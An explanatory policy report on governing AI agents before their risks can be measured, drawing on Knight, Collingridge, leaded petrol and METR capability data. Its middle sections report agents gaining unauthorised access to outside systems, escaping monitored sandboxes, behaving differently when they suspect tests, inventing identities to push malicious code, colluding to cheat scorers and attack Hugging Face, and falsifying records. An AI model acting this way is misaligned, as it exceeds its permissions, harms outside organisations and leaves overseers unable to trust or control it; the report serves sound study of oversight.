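# Governing AI agents before their risks are measurable

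## What does it mean to govern a technology whose risks cannot yet be measured?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with little human input. Software firms use agents to write and repair code, and retailers use them to deal with customers. Governments have to decide what rules, if any, should govern who may release agents, what permissions agents may have, and who is responsible when they cause damage. Regulators usually settle such questions by estimating how often a product fails and how much harm each failure causes. Nobody yet has dependable estimates for agents, but companies are already deploying them. Governing agents for now means acting without those estimates, a problem people were thinking about long before AI agents existed.

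### Agents and chatbots

Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes have to pass through a person before they do any harm, an AI agent can do harm before anyone has a chance to step in. Suppose a user has to attend a meeting in another city. A chatbot can list flights and draft an email to the hotel. If the user notices that one flight lands after the meeting starts, they can book a different one. An agent with access to the user's browser, payment card and mailbox can compare fares, buy a ticket, write to the hotel and move two appointments that clash. If it picks the wrong date, it will have spent the money and emailed several people before the user knows about it.

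The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, makes much the same distinction. In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a customer service chatbot can answer a question about an order, while an agent can use other software to process a return. GAO also acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and adapts its own plans, and the more directly it acts instead of advising a person. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a summary of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, describes a similar spectrum from the thermostat to the self-driving car. A legislator who wants to regulate agents has to either pick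 a cut-off on that spectrum or attach duties to particular powers, such as the power to spend money.

Current AI agents consist mainly of a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots, and ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding turns the model's output into commands for a browser or another program, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model as its next prompt. This loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck.

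Small errors can add up in such a loop. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and steps fail independently, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, a task of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a task of a hundred steps about 37%. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it shows why a good score on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones. When Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a library book at their 2024 workshop, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved a lot since then, and people now give them longer tasks.

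An agent's behaviour also depends on the websites, programs and other agents it interacts with, and GAO points out that many existing ways of testing AI leave out those interactions. Designers also cannot simply remove the danger and keep the product useful. An agent that books flights saves its user little work if the user has to confirm every click. Simon and colleagues report the view that an agent's usefulness comes largely from its autonomy, so that a rigid rule of human approval often defeats the purpose.

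### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does, where it means anything that might go wrong. He used it only for uncertainty that people can measure, and called the rest "uncertainty". People can measure uncertainty when they can assemble a group of similar cases. A fire insurer with records on thousands of houses knows roughly how many will burn in a year, though not which ones. A firm launching an unfamiliar product has no such group, because its situation is "in a high degree unique".

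People who cannot measure a risk still put odds on it. Knight observed that they express an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then feel about it as they would about any other probability. On paper, a 10% chance of serious harm looks the same whether it comes from insurance claims records or an expert's hunch.

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, later used a scheme that adds ignorance to risk and uncertainty. IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty* summarises it. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the likelihoods. Under ignorance, some possible outcomes have not occurred to them at all. Knight had briefly allowed for ignorance too, when he remarked that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them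 hardly counts as an error of judgement.

The travel errand shows the difference. A company whose agent has made a million similar bookings can count the duplicate charges, so those are a risk. Somebody might also plant text on a web page that tricks the agent into forwarding the user's mail. That outcome is familiar, but its frequency depends on attackers who keep changing their methods, so it is an uncertainty. Nobody can give a present example of ignorance about agents, because once someone can name an outcome, it counts as uncertainty, but there are examples from the past. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, invented the CFCs that later created the hole in the ozone layer, as Needleman and Gee recall in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. When manufacturers first put CFCs into refrigerators, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible harm.

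These distinctions matter because policy tools differ in what they need to know. Suppose a proposed rule costs *C*. For each possible harm *i*, with a loss of *L*ᵢ, the rule would lower the probability from *p*ᵢ to *q*ᵢ. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if

*C* < Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ

Under uncertainty, nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. If some of the outcomes are also unknown, which is called ignorance, a risk calculation will omit them however carefully analysts assess the others.

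| Condition | What people know | Tools they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Outcomes and probabilities | Cost-benefit tests, insurance priced from past claims, numerical limits on failure rates |
| Uncertainty | Outcomes, without probabilities | Tests against named scenarios, safety margins, cheap protection against a named harm |
| Ignorance | Only some of the outcomes | Monitoring, incident reporting, powers to halt or recall, limits on how widely a product spreads at once |

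A recall power is the authority to order a product out of use. For it to work, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the product and have the legal standing to act, but nobody has to have predicted or measured the harm beforehand. Its obvious weakness is that it cannot undo what an agent has already done. A recalled car can be repaired, whereas recalling an agent stops it from sending more emails but does not retract the ones it has already sent.

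The boundary between these conditions can also move. Knight thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity once people group them, and every month of use adds more cases. A regulator who waits a year can therefore expect better figures, but more people will depend on the technology by then.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge made this difficulty central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Later writers call the early difficulty an information problem and the later one a power problem.

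The power problem comes from entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and dependence around a technology that makes it hard to change or remove. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge also blamed the dogmatism of experts whose work is tied to the technology, and competition, because rivals who are all perfecting the same design stop looking for alternatives. An agent's code is easy to change, but an office that has stopped training people to do the agent's work will find it much harder to stop using the agent. Toner and colleagues list fading skills and dependency among the likely effects of widespread use.

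Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's cases. In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop "knocking" in its new engine, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its researcher Midgley tried substances as varied as iodine and melted butter before settling on tetraethyl lead, as Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World*. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered public health. Midgley answered that it had given the matter serious thought but had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Within two years at least ten workers at three plants had died of lead poisoning. At a public conference in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

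That is close to what happened. Needleman and Gee report that leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe at its peak in the mid-1970s. Refineries and engines had developed around the additive. The phase-out came 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning.

Lead is an imperfect example of the information problem, because people did have relevant information in 1925. Doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the nervous system, and an alcohol additive that worked equally well was available. People lacked evidence about small doses over many years, and for decades hardly anyone looked for it except the industry and the researchers it paid. Robert Kehoe, the scientist who dominated the field, held that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. Researchers have since found damage in children at 5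 micrograms and below, with no apparent safe level. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's work treats such dominance by a few experts as a general hazard, the "Kehoe problem". So time alone does not always solve the information problem. Someone has to pay for the research, and that should be someone with no stake in the results.

In *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, McEvoy (1979), one of Collingridge's doctoral students, considered what a government could do while the harm from low doses of lead was still in dispute. McEvoy ruled out cost-benefit analysis because nobody could put a value on preventing a disputed harm. Engineers could estimate the costs of prevention fairly well, so McEvoy compared ways of cutting lead from British exhausts, including filters, by their cost per microgram of lead removed from 100 millilitres of an average person's blood.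 A government could adopt a cheap option as insurance against harm that might turn out to be real, or spend the money elsewhere if every option proved expensive.

McEvoy described this as deciding in "gross ignorance", but under Stirling's scheme it counts as uncertainty, because the feared harm had been identified and doctors could measure it in the body. McEvoy admitted that the method cannot show that the premium is worth paying, so politicians still have to make that judgement. The method also needs a measure like blood lead, and many of the things that might go wrong with agents don't have one yet.

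Some later experience is more encouraging. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, accepts that technologies tend to become harder to control as their risks become better known, but rejects the conclusion that societies always act too early to know the risks or too late to make a difference. Industrial democracies have often been slow to act on pollution, but they have cut many kinds of it because chemists already understand the behaviour of the substances that even a new machine emits. Nuclear power and civil aviation lacked this advantage because their danger lay in rare failures of complicated systems. Engineers kept that danger down by building several layers of protection into a limited number of facilities and fleets run by competent organisations. The article finds risks much harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation,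 or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

AI agents have something of both. A wrongly charged card is a familiar harm with familiar remedies, whatever software caused it. But "diffuse and loosely defined" fairly describes a system that can attempt almost any task on a computer, and people are already changing how they work because of it. Many agents run on models from a handful of companies, which makes control easier because a regulator has few companies to deal with. Simon and colleagues see a danger in the same fact, because firms that rely on the same few models share the same weaknesses. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also qualifies the optimistic record, conceding that catching up late counts as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

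### Ways of acting early

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions about it. Parliamentary technology assessment is done for a legislature by its own staff, a committee or a contracted institute. The US Congress had an office for it from 1972 to 1995. Technology assessment addresses the information problem directly, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that formal assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance and have often been reduced to procedure. Anticipatory governance requires less foresight. It means building the capacity to explore possible futures and adjust a technology's course while it is still forming, without relying on one forecast.

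Other approaches address the power problem, and Collingridge himself favoured keeping options open. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo a decision and its effects, and with how much effort or expense. Booking a refundable ticket is largely reversible, while sending an email is almost irreversible. Staged deployment means expanding a system's users, permissions or tasks in steps, each depending on the results of the last. The travel agent might begin by suggesting flights, then book refundable fares below a set price, and gain access to the mailbox only after a record of sound bookings.

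Assessment takes time and staff, and a staged release holds back benefits along with harms. The power to halt a product is of little use unless an institution knows enough to use it and has enough standing to survive doing so. So there are two questions to answer together: which actions on AI agents are justified now, before anyone can measure the risks, and which institutions can take them.

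## What about AI agents can be measured, and what cannot?

Researchers can measure fairly well how difficult a task an AI agent can finish. They know much less about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, whether good behaviour in a test carries over to real work, what large groups of agents do together, and how years of relying on agents will change people. Precise figures for ability can therefore make the dangers seem better understood than they are.

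### How difficult a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by a model's "time horizon". Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results:

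*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The hours measure how hard the task is for people, and the model may finish it much faster.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

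Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an agent that handles someone's money. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real curves may have a different slope, and a fitted curve is unreliable that far from its middle, but the example shows how much the length of task a model can handle depends on the reliability a user requires.

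Measurement also gets harder as models improve, because researchers learn little from a test once a model passes nearly all of it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or more. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take people.

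METR added longer tasks for its November report, but somebody has to pay experts to attempt such tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, which would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent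 error as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. A government can safely plan around the trend, but it would have less justification for writing a particular number of hours into law as the threshold for regulating an agent.

Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them useful for training as well as testing. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show a speed-up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. METR has begun to include tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Kinniment and colleagues, however, found that models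 were also improving on work that is hard to score.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons indirectly, from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A large gap is still plausible, because people at work seldom specify a task as clearly as a test designer does.

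Even a perfect measurement of an agent's time horizon would show only what the agent can do, not how often it uses that ability to cause harm.

### How often do agents misbehave in real use?

Calculating a rate of misbehaviour requires counting both the incidents and the comparable occasions on which an incident could have happened. Both counts are hard to obtain for agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that researchers often lack a consensus on how to characterise the failures of even a single agent, or how to gauge their frequency.

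Anthropic's first count of one kind of incident was incomplete. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, dating from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

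Four cases in 481 million runs is not a usable rate. Most of those runs probably gave the agent no chance to reach an outside system. In the evaluations that produced the four cases, the agent had an internet connection by mistake and lacked the safeguards of a released model. The transcripts also came largely from testing and training, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when customers use them.

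Even in a controlled experiment, a measured rate depends on which runs are counted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. In one test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results for the least protected sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there.

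Counting incidents will probably become harder. Monitors are often AI models themselves, and they look for misbehaviour in an agent's actions and in the reasoning it writes down while working. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. If a model can do that much without written reasoning, monitors have less evidence to check.

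Outsiders have even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Even an evaluator with unusually good access may have to leave out some of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

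### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A test is a good guide to an agent's behavior only if the agent behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. That is in doubt because models can recognize that they may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

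Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *a* of cases when it suspects a test, and in a share *u* when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators will observe a rate of

0.96*a* + 0.04*u*

With *a* at zero and *u* at 10%, evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases. If the model rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, its misbehaviour rate there would be close to 10%. These values are invented. The 96% figure shows that evaluators would have trouble noticing a difference between *a* and *u*, but it is not evidence that one exists.

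Anthropic has looked for signs that its models act differently when they are aware of being tested. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

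A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well in order to pass, or it may take liberties because it thinks no real person is likely to get hurt. In the four cases Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to the open internet. If Claude acted on that description, the belief that it was in a test may have made the intrusions more likely.

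Evaluators often acknowledge this limit. When UK AISI tested two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research. But the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

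An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows a different problem with prediction. The institute was measuring agents' hacking skill by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a testing system. Staff reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 an agent had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the institute's August report, which lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

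Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate applies only to one hacking challenge, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, so its specialists had apparently not expected agents to use it this way. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations.

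Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because improvements from training would probably carry over to ordinary use, whereas good behaviour that depends on noticing the test might not.

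### What do many agents do together?

Testing agents one at a time can be misleading if they behave differently in a group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what had happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the program that scored their work. About 700 then took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

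Multiplying the number of agents by an average rate of misbehaviour would predict this poorly. Seven hundred out of tens of thousands is at most a few per cent. But Wijk and colleagues report that of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. When misbehaviour spreads between agents, failures are no longer independent, so the same average rate can mean a few scattered incidents on most days and hundreds at once on another. Testing an agent alone cannot show how readily it will join the others.

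It is also difficult to work out afterwards what a large group of agents did. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

Stranger episodes had been publicly visible a few weeks earlier. In June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week to a dormant German wiki while a moderator deleted pages, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. He presumes that OpenAI eventually shut the agents down. Such evidence helps with prediction only if somebody collects reports from unconnected places and recognises what they have in common.

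A UK minister cautioned in a written statement to the House of Commons on 7 September 2026 (HCWS314) that all of the incidents had arisen in testing or development. Developers and evaluators had given agents hacking tasks, often without the usual safeguards, so these cases don't show how often an agent that books travel or checks invoices would fail. But they affected real organisations before anyone had put the agents to ordinary work.

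One company, OpenAI, ran every agent in the Hugging Face case. Reid and colleagues distinguish such systems from those in which several organisations' agents interact under shared rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. When different organisations' agents interact, failures can emerge from interactions outside any single organisation's control. Each organisation may also hold only its own part of the record, so even counting the failures would require competing companies to cooperate.

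### What will years of use do to people?

An accounts office that hands its invoices to an agent may find after three years that its staff no longer catch errors they would once have noticed. To detect this, researchers would have to test the staff rather than the agent, which may have worked perfectly throughout. They could ask staff to check invoices unaided before the office adopts the agent and again each year afterwards, and compare the results with those of staff in similar offices that don't use one.

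Such a study has to start early. Once nearly every office uses agents, researchers will have no comparison group, and many of the people who learned the work without an agent will have retired. Researchers also have to choose in advance which skills to test. A study that tests only invoice checking might miss a decline in the ability to train new colleagues or deal with an unusual supplier.

Dependence on agents also has no obvious single measure like the blood lead level for lead exposure. It may show up as slower work during an outage, weaker judgement, or an office's reluctance to change supplier, and each needs its own records.

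### Why is it hard to assess an agent before release?

Regulators often ask for a risk assessment before an organisation puts a system into use. The assessor lists the system's activities and, for each one, the people it affects, what could go wrong and what safeguards apply. This suits a program that scores loan applications, because it does one thing and the assessor can describe it.

Nobody can write such a list for a broad-purpose agent, because users keep deciding what to ask for and the agent works out the steps. An agent that takes 6 steps and uses one of 10 tools at each step can follow a million (10⁶) sequences, before counting what it might do with each tool or how other systems might respond. Most of those sequences will be pointless or harmless, but the assessor cannot tell in advance which ones users' requests will produce.

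If an assessor describes an agent's purpose broadly, for example as "helping staff with office work", the assessment will cover almost everything but examine very little of it in detail. A narrow description allows closer examination, but the assessment stops applying as soon as a user asks for something outside that description. Either kind of assessment also goes out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model, a customer connects another tool, or a supplier begins to use agents of its own.

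UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during AI development, as they did in July. A company's assessment just before release would come too late for these risks.

Such an assessment relies on tests that are less dependable when a model suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives this as a reason to stop treating pre-release evaluation as the main form of control and to rely more on staged deployment and monitoring in use. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and other loss of control, so the tests were least dependable for the main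 behaviours evaluators wanted to rule out.

Before release, an assessor can still list the agent's permissions instead of its activities. An agent without access to a payment card cannot spend money with it, whatever the user asks. A list of permissions does not give the probability of harm, but it is much shorter than a list of everything the agent might do, and the assessor can check that it is correct.

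### Which gaps can close?

More testing could improve several of these measurements. Evaluators could pay experts to work through longer tasks and repeat each task many times to measure an agent's reliability. Developers could run large groups of agents in closed environments, with and without a way to communicate, and compare how often they misbehave. They could also publish estimates of how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, which is Cheema's main request. Evaluators and developers could do all of this before the public uses the agents, but they would need money and access.

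Researchers can learn only from real use how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices, how agents from unrelated companies affect each other, and how agents affect people's skills. To measure these things, they need companies to keep records, agree on what counts as an incident, and report the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. Rare failures remain possible even after a long run without an incident. A rate measured for one model may not hold for its successor, so some figures will be out of date before researchers finish collecting them.

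Evaluators may remain unsure whether a capable model behaves the same when it does not suspect a test. They can make tests more realistic, but they need a way to confirm that the model has not recognised them as tests. They can read the model's written reasoning, but UK AISI finds that this is becoming less dependable. Researchers may also never have useful frequencies for rare disasters where even the first would be unacceptable, and they cannot estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of.

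## Should institutions act before the evidence is in, or wait for it?

Some of the missing evidence about AI agents will come only from using them, and some may never come. A government that acts now will probably get some of its rules wrong, but waiting is also a choice, because companies will keep releasing agents in the meantime. Whether to act now depends mainly on whether acting too early or too late would be easier to correct, and on whether waiting would bring better evidence.

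Lawyers and scientists have long debated this question in terms of the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid a new activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe. These versions would have kept AI agents off the market, because nobody can yet show that they are safe.

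### The case for waiting

Early rules may regulate the wrong thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, warns that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. One of its findings provides an example. Some proposed AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

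*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that such thresholds can be poor proxies for danger, but defends them as perhaps the only workable option until governments have agencies that can evaluate the systems themselves. This is a good argument for a duty to register models, where a badly placed threshold means some unnecessary paperwork, but not for a ban.

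Companies can also design their products to avoid a rule. When a law sorts AI systems into risk categories, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) predicts that developers will split up or relabel a high-risk system to escape the stricter duties, while the harm moves somewhere less visible. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens. It proposes treating each rule as an experiment and revising it as results come in. That is a reason to make rules easy to change, but not to delay them, because regulators can't learn much about how a rule works until it is in force.

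The best-known objection to strong precaution comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that a principle of avoiding risk gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A hospital barred from using an agent to chase overdue test results avoids the agent's errors but keeps the delays. Either could cause serious harm, so regulators who must never risk such harm can neither allow the agent nor forbid it.

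Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* uses the case of cured meat to show that regulators can sometimes reduce both risks at once. Nitrites protect bacon and ham against botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s American officials considered banning them because they can react in the body to form substances that cause cancer, but a ban would have increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which inhibits the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the harmful substances. Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that counts only one of the risks, but it is compatible with early action that addresses both. Sunstein has also defended extra precaution where a harm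 may be catastrophic or irreversible.

Precaution can deprive people of useful products, and even the prospect of a rule may be enough to do so. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. The fall suggests that companies react early, though it does not show how many patients missed a better implant or escaped a dangerous one. *A compass for health* (Tickner, Kriebel and Wright, 2003) describes a similar complaint from supporters of genetically modified food, who said that precaution would block the technology because of a hypothetical risk, to the detriment of hungry people in poorer countries. The paper replies that precaution can steer inventors towards safer ways of meeting the same need, but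 this works only where a safer way exists. An agent that prepares payments for a person to approve could partly replace one that pays by itself, but it would save less work.

Rules can protect large companies from competition too. Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a small developer's agent may have access to just as many bank accounts as a large developer's. Waiting can also limit competition. Gans points out that commercial pressure tends to concentrate development on a few designs. By the time a harm is discovered, the leading design may be so far ahead that nobody can easily switch, as happened with nuclear reactors after early designs were chosen by military criteria.

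The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have applied the case for restraint to AI. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades because organisations adapt slowly, and they think this will leave people time to respond. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, than restrict who may develop powerful models. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' safeguards.

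This argument relies on adoption being slow. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. The figure does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because asking a chatbot a question is very different from reorganising a firm around agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with their argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Resilience also helps less when a loss is permanent. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering better information about how AI is used and how it fails, a position close to that of people who want to regulate sooner.

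### The case for acting

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems become more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting early may entrench the wrong measures. This is much the same as the Collingridge dilemma, but faster. At the rate METR measured, by the time a year-long study of agents appeared, newer agents could handle tasks about ten times as long as the studied agents could.

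Casper and colleagues argue that requiring proof before any regulation can also keep that proof from emerging, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later find the document.

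Some harms are easier to document than others. Researchers can easily check whether a language model insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to. Subtler bias in the words the model associates with that group is harder to detect and can survive such training. If policymakers act only on well-documented harms, they will neglect some others just because they are hard to study.

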